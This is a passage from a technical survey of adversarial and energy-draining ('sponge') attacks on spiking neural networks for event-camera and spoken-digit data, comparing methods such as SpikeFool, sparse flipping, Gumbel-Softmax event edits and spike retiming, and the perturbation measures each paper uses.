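SpikeFool had a 70% success rate and a median of 491 on the same dataset, so ranking cells by gradient and flipping the top ones worked about as well as SpikeFool's more elaborate geometric method.

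### Comparison with SpikeFool

The table gives success rates within 800 flips on 100 correctly classified recordings per dataset.

| Dataset | SpikeFool, training curve | Sparse dynamic, training curve | Sparse dynamic, fitted curve | Median flips, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 93% | 93% | 99% | 171 |
| DVS-Gesture | 16% | 38% | 52% | 769.5 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 70% | 78% | 82% | 303 |

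Without a limit on flips, the new attack succeeded on every recording in all three datasets. On DVS-Gesture, SpikeFool's median of 1,908 flips excludes its failed attacks, so the real gap between the two attacks is wider than the difference between their medians. The new attack's mean on that dataset, 1,732 flips, is more than twice its median because some gestures took far more flips than most.

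The paper's headline result is 82% attack success on CIFAR10-DVS with 0.24% of the pixels changed. That percentage is the full budget of 800 flips out of 327,680 cells. The median attack uses 303 flips, or 0.09% of the grid.

With the training curve, SpikeFool and the sparse dynamic attack tie on N-MNIST at 800 flips. At 200 flips, the sparse dynamic attack leads by 23% to 15%, and the fitted curve raises its success rate to 63%. The same curve lowers SpikeFool's success rate within 800 flips from 93% to 27% on N-MNIST and from 70% to 8% on CIFAR10-DVS. This is probably because SpikeFool uses gradient size to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, so a curve that ranks cells well but gets the scale wrong makes that estimate inaccurate. The sparse dynamic attack uses gradients only to shortlist cells.

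The new attack is also faster than SpikeFool. With the training curve, it took 7.48 seconds per N-MNIST recording, compared with 12.44 seconds for SpikeFool. The fitted curve reduced the new attack's time to 0.95 seconds.

### Time bins and leak

The number of time bins affects the result more than the choice of attack does. Lun and colleagues attacked CIFAR10-DVS networks that divide the recordings into 5, 10 or 20 bins.

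| Bins | Clean accuracy | SpikeFool, within 800 flips | Sparse dynamic, within 800 flips | Sparse dynamic, median flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.5% | 99% | 100% | 86.5 |
| 10 | 78.2% | 70% | 82% | 303 |
| 20 | 82.4% | 11% | 13% | 2,570 |

Going from 5 to 20 bins makes the grid four times as large but raises the median number of flips thirtyfold, so setting the budget as a share of cells would not have compensated for the increase. At 20 bins, the new attack's advantage almost disappears. It also failed on 11 recordings even without a limit on flips. Finer bins may make the network harder to fool, or they may only make the search harder, since the gradient has to pass back through more time steps. These tests can't distinguish between the two.

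More leak also made the networks harder to fool. Fooling a CIFAR10-DVS network that keeps all its voltage from step to step ($\tau = 1$) took a median of 105.5 flips, compared with 402 for one that keeps a quarter ($\tau = 0.25$). SpikeFool shows the same trend, with medians of 253 and 896.5. The benefit appeared under both attacks, plausibly because a leaky neuron soon loses the effect of an added spike. In the L-infinity tests on images, however, the apparent benefit of the leak disappeared under a better gradient.

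In one CIFAR10-DVS example, the attack changed the network's prediction from ship to airplane by flipping only 0.05% of the cells, all in the first two of ten frames. Lun and colleagues infer that the network relies mainly on those frames. The network's neurons keep half their voltage at each step, so stored charge can't easily explain why early flips work so well here.

### Attacks on single recordings, on any recording and on speech

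Raptis and Stratigopoulos also follow gradients but build their perturbations directly out of whole spikes. Their 2025 paper presents one attack tailored to a single recording and another that produces a universal patch. The first never failed on N-MNIST or DVS-Gesture, and on N-MNIST it changed 0.0305% of the grid, or about 212 cells. The universal patch succeeds less often (87.6% on average) but requires no computation for new recordings.

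That paper was also the first to attack a spiking network for sound, using the Spiking Heidelberg Digits. The two researchers' later work divides these recordings into 700 frequency channels and 250 four-millisecond bins. An event has no position or sign, so flipping an empty cell adds a brief pulse in one frequency band. The attack needs only a binary grid and a gradient, so the input doesn't have to be an image.

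The attack's success rate on spoken digits may partly reflect the classifier's low accuracy. The later paper's network classifies 76.15% of clean spoken digits correctly, compared with 98.2% for its N-MNIST counterpart, so many recordings are probably close to a decision boundary even before an attack.

### Sponge attacks

In July 2026, the same two researchers used a flip budget in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* to make a network consume more energy without changing its answer. On an event-driven chip, each spike triggers one operation at every outgoing connection of the neuron that fired. The attacker therefore wants more spikes, particularly from neurons with many outgoing connections.

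For a given recording, the attack assigns each cell $i$ a flip strength $m_i$ and computes

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + (1-2x_i)\,m_i.$$

This has the same form as the relaxed problem in the six-cell example. The software rounds each $\tilde{x}_i$ to 0 or 1 before running the network, so a cell flips when $m_i$ exceeds 0.5. For the backward pass it ignores the rounding. It then adjusts the strengths to minimise

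$$w_f\sum_n (T-s_n) + \frac{w_p}{z+10^{-7}} + w_v\,\text{Var}(x-x'),$$

where $s_n$ is the number of spikes from neuron $n$ over $T$ steps, $z$ is the number from the output neuron of the originally predicted class, and $x'$ is the attacked recording. The weights $w_f$, $w_p$ and $w_v$ set the balance.

The sum pushes every neuron towards firing at every step. The fraction keeps the predicted class active, but its effect weakens quickly as $z$ grows, and it doesn't account for increases in the activity of other classes. The variance acts as the perturbation budget. If $k$ of $N$ cells flip and $k$ is much smaller than $N$, the variance is close to $k/N$, so each flip is penalized.

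In the universal version, the device uses one fixed mask to flip the same cells in every recording. To make the mask, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) average the gradient of the first term over ten training recordings per class, convert the average into flip probabilities, and draw the mask from them. The table covers both versions. Its energy values are estimates based on Intel's published figure of 23.6 picojoules per operation on its first Loihi chip.

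| Dataset | Attack | Flips | Network spikes | Operations | Predictions kept | Energy per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | single recording | 5,494 | × 1.87 | × 1.50 | 99.5% | 3.40 → 5.06 mJ |
| N-MNIST | universal | 2,936 | × 1.39 | × 1.19 | 91% | 3.40 → 4.04 mJ |
| Spoken digits | single recording | 2,167 | × 1.80 | × 1.61 | 99.9% | 59 → 93 µJ |
| Spoken digits | universal | 304 | × 1.33 | × 1.24 | 73% | 59 → 73 µJ |
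| DVS-Gesture | single recording | 54,569 | × 2.46 | × 2.60 | 98.5% | 8.98 → 22.22 mJ |
| DVS-Gesture | universal | 30,465 | × 1.05 | × 1.09 | 89% | 8.98 → 9.79 mJ |

The attack on single recordings keeps nearly all predictions but is too slow for live use. Finding the best perturbation for a 1.45-second gesture took four minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 4.6 seconds for an N-MNIST recording and 1.1 seconds for a spoken digit.

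The paper describes the universal mask as the realistic threat, because building it takes about a minute and applying it takes almost no time. But the mask is much easier to notice. On spoken digits, it changed 27% of the predictions and lowered accuracy from 76.15% to 65.8% with only 304 flips, even though these were not chosen to cause errors. On N-MNIST, it delayed the network's final decision by an average of 42 of the 300 time steps.

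The paper also does not compare the mask with a random one of the same size. With the published N-MNIST settings, a cell with zero gradient still has about a 0.25% chance of flipping, so the procedure would produce roughly 1,700 flips even if the gradient were zero everywhere. Part of the energy increase may come simply from feeding the network more events.

The mask might also be hard to apply outside software. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) suggest applying it with stuck camera pixels, a fixed light or a compromised sensor driver. A driver can add and remove events at chosen times, but a light cannot delete the events that the mask should remove. The tests also start every recording at the same point of the mask, but a live stream has no such starting point.

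The universal mask would waste little energy in absolute terms. At one gesture per second, it would waste about 7 watt-hours in a year, less than one charge of a typical smartphone, though even that might matter for a sensor with a very small battery. The estimate excludes the chip's constant power use and the energy needed to update voltages, so the relative increase on a real device could be smaller. But the paper's formula counts only spikes from the network's own neurons, so it also excludes the operations that added input events trigger in the first layer.

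### One attack, three percentages

Papers on sparse attacks report the number of flips as a raw count, as a share of all cells, or as a share of existing spikes. Yu and colleagues report what share of the existing spikes their budgets cover on ten-bin grids. Their figures imply about 2,800 spikes per recording for N-MNIST, 163,000 for DVS-Gesture and 104,000 for CIFAR10-DVS. At those counts, the budget of 800 flips used for the sparse dynamic attack would be about 29% of the existing spikes for N-MNIST, 0.5% for DVS-Gesture and 0.8% for CIFAR10-DVS.

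| Dataset | Flips allowed | Share of cells | Share of existing spikes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 800 | 3.5% | 28% | 99% |
| DVS-Gesture | 800 | 0.24% | 0.49% | 52% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 800 | 0.24% | 0.77% | 82% |

The 0.24% reported for CIFAR10-DVS rises to 0.77% when the 800 flips are measured as a share of existing spikes. The same number of flips could erase more than a quarter of an N-MNIST recording, so the 99% success rate there is much less remarkable than the 82% on CIFAR10-DVS.

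The differences are larger between papers that use different time bins. Orchard and colleagues report an average of 4,172 events per N-MNIST recording, which can serve as a common denominator.

| Attack on N-MNIST | Time bins | Flips | Share of cells | Flips as a share of original events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparse dynamic attack | 10 | 171 | 0.74% | 4.1% |
| Raptis and Stratigopoulos, single recording | 300 | 212 | 0.03% | 5.1% |
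| SpikeFool | 60 | 256 | 0.18% | 6.1% |
| sponge, universal | 300 | 2,936 | 0.42% | 70% |
| sponge, single recording | 300 | 5,494 | 0.79% | 132% |

The sparse dynamic attack flips a share of cells 24 times larger than the attack by Raptis and Stratigopoulos does, but it uses fewer flips. Its share is about the same as that of the sponge attack on single recordings, which uses 32 times as many flips. The attacks in the first three rows use similar numbers of flips, even though their shares of cells differ widely. These rows can't be used to rank the attacks, because the networks differ and finer bins can make attacks harder.

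Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe their measure as the share of spikes flipped, but the formula divides by all cells. Their comparison with SpikeFool therefore uses percentages from grids of different sizes. For gestures, they say SpikeFool used 145 time steps, but the experiments in *Adversarial attacks on spiking convolutional neural networks for event-based vision* used 20. SpikeFool's 200 flips are 0.03% of a 20-bin grid, 0.004% of a 145-bin grid and 0.0004% of the 1,450-bin grid in the sponge experiments.

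The sponge attacks on N-MNIST are large relative to the number of events already in a recording. The universal mask falls almost entirely on empty cells, so it adds about 70% to the number of events. Orchard and colleagues report the spread for events of each sign, which implies that the standard deviation of the total is at most about 1,200. The mask therefore shifts an average recording by at least 2.4 standard deviations, and a monitor that only counts events over several recordings would probably detect it.

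This denominator also depends on how the software stores the recording. The sparse dynamic attack's 171 flips equal 4.1% of the number of camera events but 6.1% of the occupied cells in a ten-bin grid, because several events can share a cell.

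## Attacks on the raw list of events

The sparse attacks on binary frames assume the attacker can write to the grid, but an attacker may be able to edit only the list of events. L1 is then the number of events added and deleted or, for attacks that move events, the sum of the sizes of the time shifts.

### Why the list may be the only way in

If a deployed system accepts only events, as Yao and colleagues argue, an attacker who has computed a damaging grid must find a list of events that produces it. The difficulty depends on the binning rule. If each cell holds a count, a suitable list is easy to find, and Büchel and colleagues did something similar for their chip. The conversion is much harder to reverse in systems that spread each event over time with a decaying curve or process event times with a small trained network. Yao and colleagues tested networks that use plain counts, so their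 experiments don't cover these harder conversions, where their argument is strongest.

Binning also changes the size of a perturbation. Bins of fixed duration usually shrink it, as in the earlier examples of merged and retimed events. But Yao and colleagues mostly divide a recording into 16 frames by number of events instead of by time, so a single edit can affect many frames. Suppose 12 events fill three frames of four. Inserting an event at the start moves the last event of the first frame into the second and the last event of the second into the third. This changes up to five cells. With 16 frames, one insertion can change up to 31, so the grid's L1 size is a lower limit on the number of inserted events only if the bins have fixed edges.

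### Three values for every position

Yao and colleagues treat each position in space and time as a choice between an event of sign −1, no event (0) and an event of sign +1. The attack is targeted and adjusts three scores per position, $\alpha_{-1}$, $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, which act as log probabilities. A choice between three values has no useful derivative, so the attack uses a method called Gumbel-Softmax. It adds random noise $g_j$ from a Gumbel distribution to each score and computes

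$$\hat p_j = \frac{\exp((\alpha_j+g_j)/\kappa)}{\sum_l \exp((\alpha_l+g_l)/\kappa)}.$$

The value with the highest noisy score wins. With Gumbel noise, each value wins with exactly its assigned probability. Suppose the probabilities of −1, 0 and +1 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise is 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3. The noisy scores are −0.31, 0.30 and −2.60, so 0 wins and the position has no event. The formula gives soft values of 0.37, 0.51 and 0.12 at a temperature $\kappa$ of 2, and almost exactly 0, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 0.1. The network receives the winning value, while the backward pass uses the soft values because they have a derivative.

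An average CIFAR10-DVS recording has about 3.3 billion possible positions at the resolution the paper uses, far too many to optimise. The attack therefore uses only the positions of the original events and of the events in one recording of the target class. If the two recordings are about the same size, this leaves about 400,000 positions.

The sparsity norm is the L1 penalty described earlier, with a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$. The separate upper bound on the total number of events follows from the choice of positions, which prevents the attacked recording from containing more events than the original and target recordings combined.

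### Success rates and the true size of the changes

Yao and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified recordings per dataset. The table gives targeted success rates for three spiking networks, and the paper's measure of events added or removed.

| Dataset | SEW ResNet-34 | Spiking ResNet-18 | Spiking VGG-11 | Events added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-DVS | 72.2% | 64.8% | 55.0% | 15–17% |
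| DVS-Gesture | 86.7% | 62.2% | 52.9% | 17–19% |
| N-MNIST | 53.1% | 78.6% | 75.0% | 14–16% |

A version of FGSM adapted to event lists never exceeded a 20% success rate. Untargeted attacks on the two ResNets succeeded on 76% to 99% of recordings. When the attack could submit fractional values, targeted success on the ResNets rose to between 89% and 100%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from having to use whole events.

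The last column greatly understates the perturbation. The appendix by Yao and colleagues also gives the average number of entries that the attack changed.

| Dataset | Original events | Events after attack | Changed entries (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-DVS | 201,900 | 267,000 | 195,000 |
| DVS-Gesture | 319,200 | 450,700 | 346,100 |
| N-MNIST | 3,900 | 5,300 | 3,800 |

The attack changes about as many entries as the recording has events. The 14–19% in the first table appears to be the net change in the number of events, so insertions and deletions cancel out. The L1 size is larger than the L0 size if the attack reverses any signs.

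Most of these changes may be random. The published algorithm starts each position with a score of 1 for its current value and 0 for the other two. With Gumbel noise, an event keeps its value with probability $e/(e+2)$, or 57.6%, and takes each of the other two values with probability 21.2%. Before any optimisation, a draw therefore deletes about 21% of the original events and reverses the sign of another 21%. If the attack uses no positions from a target recording, the mean squared change should be $0.212\times1+0.212\times4=1.06$, with a net loss of 21% of the events. The appendix reports these same two values for this case on CIFAR10-DVS. Adding all positions from a target recording of equal size should give 0.74, and the reported value is 0.76.

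This would also explain why the L1 penalty does so little to limit the perturbation. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 100 reduced the success rate in most tests but left the number of added or removed events almost unchanged, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the sampling. The attack makes up to 40 draws per round and stops as soon as one of them produces the target class. On CIFAR10-DVS, using 40 draws instead of 10 raised the success rate against SEW ResNet-34 from 49.1% to 72.2%. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to the lower variance of the gradient, but more draws also give the attacker more chances to produce the target class by luck.

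The target recording also contributes a lot. The same noise initially fills about 42% of its positions, so the attacked recording starts as a blend of two real ones. Against SEW ResNet-34 on CIFAR10-DVS, the attack succeeded 72.2% of the time with positions from the target class, 21% to 26% with positions from other classes or random positions, and 8.2% with no extra positions. Blending the recordings without optimising any scores would be a useful control. Undoing unnecessary edits after a success, as the sparse dynamic attack does, would show how many of the 195,000 changes the attack needs.

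On binary grids, the method had targeted success rates of 87% to 98% against the ResNets. In most tests, this was slightly below the earlier attack by Liang and colleagues, which had rates of 93% to 99.8%. The newer method's advantage is therefore that it works through the event interface.

### Shifted times and null events

Lee and Myung had attacked event lists two years earlier, but they targeted ordinary convolutional networks. These networks use a grid in which each event adds its timestamp, weighted by a smooth curve, instead of a count of one. A small time shift therefore changes the grid slightly, so the attacker can compute a gradient with respect to each event's time. In a plain count grid, that gradient is zero except where an event crosses the edge of a bin.

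One part of the attack uses PGD to shift the existing events in time, with an L-infinity limit on how far each event can move. With ten time bins, the limit is a tenth of the recording, which is the width of one bin. With five bins or one, it is a fifth of the recording.

The other part adds events. PGD can move an event but can't create one, so Lee and Myung first place "null events" at time 0 in empty locations. Real timestamps are greater than 0, and a timestamp of 0 contributes nothing to the grid. The gradient at each null event shows whether moving it to a later time would raise the loss. The attack keeps the top 1%, gives them random times and then adjusts those times with PGD. This wouldn't work directly with a count grid, because an event at time 0 would still add one to the count.

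Lee and Myung tested both parts on N-Caltech101, an event-camera version of a set of object photographs. The table gives untargeted success rates for three versions of their main network.

| Time bins | Shifting only | Adding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.5% | 14.7% | 95.9% |
| 5 | 96.1% | 24.6% | 100% |
| 1 | 96.0% | 61.5% | 99.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 97.95% is the average for the combined attack over these and four other settings. Shifting alone averages about 96%, so the added events contribute little to untargeted attacks. They can matter more for targeted attacks, where they raised success from 41.6% to 69.5% with ten bins.

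A larger time limit sometimes made the attack less effective. With ten bins, raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.25 of the recording lowered the success rate from 95.5% to 90.7%. Lee and Myung suggest that the camera's repeated motion makes neighbouring bins similar, so an event that moves far enough may fit in again. But an attacker with a larger limit can choose smaller shifts, so the drop comes from the search, which took only three steps.

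### When the attacker doesn't know the bins

The success of Lee and Myung's attacks also depends strongly on the binning. When they submitted recordings optimised for ten bins to a network with one bin, only 0.72% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 27.5% in the opposite direction. Shifts that move events between narrow bins mostly disappear when those bins are merged.

Li (2025), in *Self-Ensemble as Defense for Event-Based Adversarial Attack against Spiking Neural Networks*, proposes a defence against attacks tuned to one number of frames. The same spiking network processes a recording several times, each time with a different number of frames, and the system combines the answers. Such an attack may corrupt one answer and leave the majority correct.

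The number of frames is often called the latency, and lowering it saves energy. In *Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2025) attack networks whose latency can change. They replace binary spikes with continuous values during optimisation and adaptively sample different latencies, so that one altered event list has to work for many of them. Extra terms in the loss keep the list sparse and similar to a real recording. On N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS, N-Caltech101 and DVS-Gesture, they report higher success rates than existing attacks across various latencies.

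This weakens the assumption behind Li's defence that an attack targets one frame count. An attack on the ensemble should therefore optimise against all the frame counts together. A defender could still choose frame counts at random, but this may offer little protection if the attacker has sampled the whole range.

### Events as points in space and time

Some networks treat each event as a point with coordinates $(x,y,t)$ instead of putting events on a grid. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams*, attack three of these networks, PointNet, PointNet++ and EventMamba, none of which is spiking. Their attack, ST-ADV, moves events in all three coordinates but never adds or deletes events or changes their signs.

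The attack minimises a misclassification loss plus a weighted distance penalty, and searches for a suitable weight for each recording. For each event, the software also finds up to ten neighbours in space and time, and another ten among later events only. It then adds half of each group's weighted average shift to the event's own shift, so neighbouring events tend to move together.

ST-ADV succeeded on every recording in all nine combinations of three networks and three datasets. A simpler attack based on the Carlini–Wagner loss succeeded on at least 99.77%, so ST-ADV's main improvement is in the size of the shifts. The table compares the two attacks on DVS-Gesture.

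| Network | L2 size, simpler attack → ST-ADV | Average time shift, simpler attack → ST-ADV |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.094 → 0.089 | 0.07% → 0.06% |
| PointNet++ | 0.693 → 0.346 | 0.95% → 0.43% |
| EventMamba | 1.128 → 1.020 | 1.54% → 1.38% |

The average time shift, as a share of the recording's length, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|t_i'-t_i|}{t_{\max}-t_{\min}}.$$

This is the L1 norm of the time shifts divided by the number of events and the duration. Ren and colleagues use it only to report distortion and don't set a limit on it. For EventMamba, the reported value would correspond to an average shift of about 14 milliseconds in a one-second recording.

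They also report the Chamfer distance, based on the average distance between each event and the nearest event in the other recording, and the Hausdorff distance, based on the largest of these distances. A fifth measure compares "time surfaces", maps of how recently each pixel fired.

Nearest-neighbour distances can be zero even when events move far. If two events of opposite sign swap places, the recording changes but the set of coordinates does not, so the distance is zero. The penalty inside ST-ADV measures distance only from attacked events to original ones, so it would also be zero if every event moved onto the position of a single original event. The L2 size would be above zero in both cases, because it compares each event with its own earlier position.

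The 100% success rate also depends on the model having no defence. Three standard methods for cleaning point clouds reduced ST-ADV's success against EventMamba to 41–62% on DVS-Gesture, 16–37% on N-Caltech101 and 46–47% on N-MNIST. An attack that accounted for the cleaning step might regain some of the lost success.

Ren and colleagues state that the attack works in the network's continuous input space and need not be physically realisable. A camera reports whole pixel coordinates, so an interface that accepts only valid events would round the positions. Rounding would remove shifts of less than half a pixel, and the attack may then fail.

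### A price for moving an event

A count of events is still a good budget for the attack by Yao and colleagues, provided that it includes every insertion, deletion and reversal, not just the net change. It works badly for attacks that move events, such as ST-ADV. These moves leave the number of events the same, so the net change is zero, while a count of altered events may include every event in the recording, even if each moves only slightly.

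Dipu and colleagues tested an attack on DVS-Gesture that could move 10% of the events in time. It fooled a convolutional SNN 34.7% of the time when each event could move by only one fine time slot, and 75.7% of the time when each could move anywhere within a window of eight slots. Attacks that only move spikes, such as the one by Yu and colleagues, therefore need a limit on delay as well as on the number of events moved.

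One way to combine the two is to give each move a price:

$$D = n_{\text{added}} + n_{\text{deleted}} + \sum_{i\ \text{moved}} \min\!\left(2,\ \frac{|\Delta t_i|}{a}+\frac{|\Delta x_i|+|\Delta y_i|}{b}\right).$$

Here $a$ is the time shift that counts as much as one insertion, and $b$ is the corresponding distance in pixels. Moving an event counts for at most 2, because the attacker could instead delete it and insert a new one elsewhere. A sign reversal would count as one deletion and one insertion. Neuroscientists use a similar measure, the Victor–Purpura distance, to compare recordings of spikes.

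With $a$ set to 10 milliseconds, moving 300 events by 1 millisecond each adds 30 to the perturbation size, while moving one event by 50 milliseconds adds 2. If $a$ and $b$ are tiny, every move adds 2, as under L1 on a very fine grid. If they are huge, moving events adds almost nothing, and only insertions and deletions matter.

The camera's timing error would be a sensible starting point for $a$, because smaller shifts are hard to distinguish from sensor noise. But many small shifts in the same direction could still form a visible pattern, and the formula doesn't account for that. Researchers should therefore publish the numbers of added, deleted and moved events and the distribution of the shifts alongside $D$, so that others can recalculate it with different weights.

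## Moving spikes in time under a total-delay budget

Yu and colleagues published a retiming attack in February 2026 that only moves existing spikes in time. It works on binned event recordings, and its L1 budget limits the number of time bins each spike moves, added up over all spikes. L1 is therefore measured in time bins rather than events.

### Three budgets for one set of shifts

The attack is white-box and untargeted. Each spike keeps its pixel and its sign, so it can only slide along one row of the grid, which is usually ten bins long. The attacker may not add or delete a spike, push one off the end of the row, or put two in the same cell. If spike $i$ moves by $\delta_i$ bins, the three budgets are

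$$\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \sum_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \#\{i:\delta_i\ne0\}\le\varepsilon.$$

The budgets for moving spikes in time limit the largest shift, the total shift and the number of spikes moved. These are the L-infinity, L1 and L0 sizes of the list of shifts, which differ from the corresponding sizes of the resulting change to the spike grid.

| Change | L1 on the grid | Largest shift | Total shift | Spikes moved |
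|---|---|---|---|---|
| one spike moves from bin 3 to bin 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one spike moves from bin 3 to bin 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| five spikes at different pixels move by one bin each | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The ordinary L1 budget treats the first two changes alike, but the total shift does not.

The two grids are enough to compute the smallest total shift between them. For each row, let $C[t]$ and $C'[t]$ be the number of spikes up to and including bin $t$, before and after the attack. The smallest total shift for the row is $\sum_t|C'[t]-C[t]|$, known as the earth mover's distance. For the move from bin 3 to bin 8, the running counts differ by one in bins 3 to 7, so the sum is 5.

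The number of moved spikes is less well defined than the total shift. If a row has spikes in bins 1 and 2 before the attack and in bins 2 and 3 afterwards, either both spikes moved by one bin or the first moved by two. The total shift is 2 either way.

### The Victor–Purpura distance

A total-shift budget can't describe an attacker who also adds or deletes spikes. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Jonathan Victor and Keith Purpura devised a distance that covers all three kinds of edit. Adding or deleting a spike counts as 1, and moving one by $\Delta t$ counts as $q|\Delta t|$, as Dikmen (2026) notes in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*. The distance between two recordings is the smallest total for any set of edits that turns one into the other. As with the combined measure for event lists, moving a single spike never adds more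 than 2.

The parameter $q$ sets the time scale. At $q=0.2$ per bin, the one-bin move adds 0.2 to the distance and the five-bin move adds 1. At $q=0.5$ they add 0.5 and 2, because deleting the spike and inserting it five bins away adds 2, less than the 2.5 for shifting it. Once $q$ reaches 2 per bin, every move adds 2 and the distance equals the ordinary L1 size on a binary grid.

When spikes move among ten time bins, the Victor–Purpura distance is exactly $q$ times the smallest total shift for any positive $q$ up to 2/9, because moving a spike even the full nine bins then adds no more to the distance than deleting it and inserting another. The total-shift budget is therefore a Victor–Purpura budget for an attacker who can only move spikes.

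### How the attack chooses its shifts

A spike can only move by whole bins, so the loss has no useful gradient with respect to its shift. The attack therefore gives each spike a score for every bin it could occupy and turns the scores into probabilities. Each round has three steps.

1. *Soft retiming* spreads each spike over the bins in proportion to its probabilities. A spike with probabilities of 0.2 for staying in bin 3, 0.5 for bin 4 and 0.3 for bin 5 becomes three fractions of a spike. This blurred recording changes smoothly with the scores.
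2. *Strict projection* produces a valid recording. The software lists all possible moves, sorts them by probability and goes down the list once. It accepts a move if the target cell is free and the budget allows it. Under the total-shift budget, a three-bin move uses three units.
3. The network runs on the valid recording, while the backward pass uses the blurred one. The software then adjusts each score according to the sign of its gradient.

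The attack maximises the loss minus two penalties. The first applies when the probabilities put more than one expected spike in a cell. The second applies when the expected total shift, or the expected number of moves, exceeds the budget.

The order of the moves can change the result. Suppose a row has spikes in bins 2 and 4 and the budget is three bins. If the spike in bin 4 moves to bin 5 first, the spike in bin 2 can then move to bin 4. If the move from 2 to 4 comes first, the projection rejects it permanently because bin 4 is still occupied.

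Sorting by probability also works poorly under the total-shift budget because it ignores the length of each move. A nine-bin move with a probability of 0.31 goes ahead of a one-bin move with a probability of 0.30, even though it uses nine times as much of the budget. The budget penalty has to compensate by making long moves less probable. When Yu and colleagues removed this penalty, success on binary gesture recordings fell from 98.5% to 76.6% at a total shift of 8,000. With a limit of 4,000 moved spikes, where every move counts the same, success fell only from 98.9% to 93.0%.

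### Success under each budget

The table gives success rates over all correctly classified DVS-Gesture test recordings, each stored as a binary grid with ten bins. ResNet18 and VGGSNN are convolutional networks, and SpikingResformer also uses attention layers. All three have clean accuracies between 91.7% and 95.1%.

| Budget | ResNet18 | VGGSNN | SpikingResformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| total shift 2,000 | 52.6% | 53.3% | 64.4% |
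| total shift 4,000 | 84.7% | 89.8% | 87.3% |
| total shift 8,000 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 spikes moved | 27.7% | 55.8% | 43.8% |
| 2,000 spikes moved | 67.9% | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 spikes moved | 98.5% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| largest shift 1 | 98.9% | 96.4% | 92.1% |

An average recording has about 163,000 spikes on this grid, so moving 2,000 of them affects about 1.2%. Attacks on N-MNIST succeed with smaller budgets, but they move a larger share of the spikes. Moving 400 spikes, or 14.2% of the total, fooled three networks on 98.5% to 100% of the digits.

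A limit of one bin per spike allows by far the largest total shift of any budget in the table, though it sounds like the tightest. All 163,000 spikes can move, for a total shift of up to 163,000 bins, about twenty times the 8,000 that already fools every network at least 98% of the time. The rule of one spike per cell blocks some of these moves, since about half the cells are full, but many remain possible. Attacks under the same one-bin limit succeeded on 98.9% to 100% of N-MNIST recordings and on all the CIFAR10-DVS recordings.

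These success rates are lower limits on what an ideal attacker could achieve. Every moved spike uses at least one unit of total shift, so any attack with a total shift of 2,000 moves at most 2,000 spikes. An ideal attacker would therefore succeed at least as often under a limit of 2,000 moved spikes as under a total-shift budget of 2,000. But on CIFAR10-DVS with ResNet18, the attack succeeded on 51 of 100 recordings under the total-shift budget and on only 42 under the limit on moved spikes, so the second search missed at least nine recordings for which a successful attack existed.

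Under the total-delay budget, the attack usually moves events in the gesture data by a single time bin. It tends to delay events triggered by brightening and advance those triggered by darkening. Many of the moved events belong to the background, while the hand and arm movements stay largely intact.

Shifts computed on one network also work on others. With 4,000 moved spikes, shifts computed on VGGSNN made ResNet18 misclassify 81.0% of gestures and SpikingResformer 55.4%. Forcing a network to predict a chosen class is harder. When the target was class 0, success on VGGSNN fell from 98.5% to 57.3% at a total shift of 8,000.

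### Integer grids and finer bins

Networks that receive event counts resist retiming better. The table compares VGGSNN on the two kinds of gesture grid.

| Budget | Binary grid | Integer grid |
|---|---|---|
| total shift 2,000 | 53.3% | 14.7% |
| total shift 4,000 | 89.8% | 31.9% |
| total shift 8,000 | 98.5% | 55.0% |
| 4,000 spikes or cells moved | 98.9% | 67.4% |
| largest shift 1 | 96.4% | 65.9% |

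Yu and colleagues suggest that a binary network learns to rely on whether a cell is occupied, so moving an isolated spike switches a feature on or off. Counts vary more than binary values, and the network's normalisation layers divide by that variation, so a given change has less effect.

However, the two columns may not use the same unit. The main text of the paper splits each count into single events, whereas the algorithm in its appendix moves the whole cell. If the appendix is right, shifting a cell of twelve events by one bin uses one unit of total shift. The integer attacker then moves more events for the same budget and still does worse. But it can't move only some of a cell's events, so a more flexible attack could narrow the gap.

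The total shift is counted in bins, so its unit also depends on bin width. Going from 10 to 40 bins makes each bin a quarter as long, so the same budget allows a quarter of the delay in seconds. On the binary grid, this change cut attack success from 98.5% to 29.1% at a total shift of 8,000. The shorter delay can't be the whole explanation, because success also fell from 98.9% to 13.3% with a budget of 4,000 moved spikes, which doesn't depend on bin length. Yu and colleagues point out that finer bins create more occupied cells, so an attacker has to move more of them for the same effect. Reporting the total shift in seconds, alongside the number of bins, would at least remove the change of unit.

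### Comparison with adding and deleting spikes

Yu and colleagues also ran SpikeFool and the sparse dynamic attack on the same binary recordings and networks. For the retiming attack, the budget is the number of spikes moved, and for the other two it is the number of cells changed.

| Dataset and network | Budget | Retiming | SpikeFool | Sparse dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, ResNet18 | 200 | 78.9% | 12.5% | 62.1% |
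| N-MNIST, ResNet18 | 400 | 100% | 69.7% | 98.8% |
| DVS-Gesture, ResNet18 | 2,000 | 67.9% | 34.3% | 82.4% |
| DVS-Gesture, ResNet18 | 4,000 | 98.5% | 72.9% | 91.2% |
| DVS-Gesture, VGGSNN | 2,000 | 87.2% | 18.9% | 67.1% |
| DVS-Gesture, VGGSNN | 4,000 | 98.9% | 25.5% | 85.0% |
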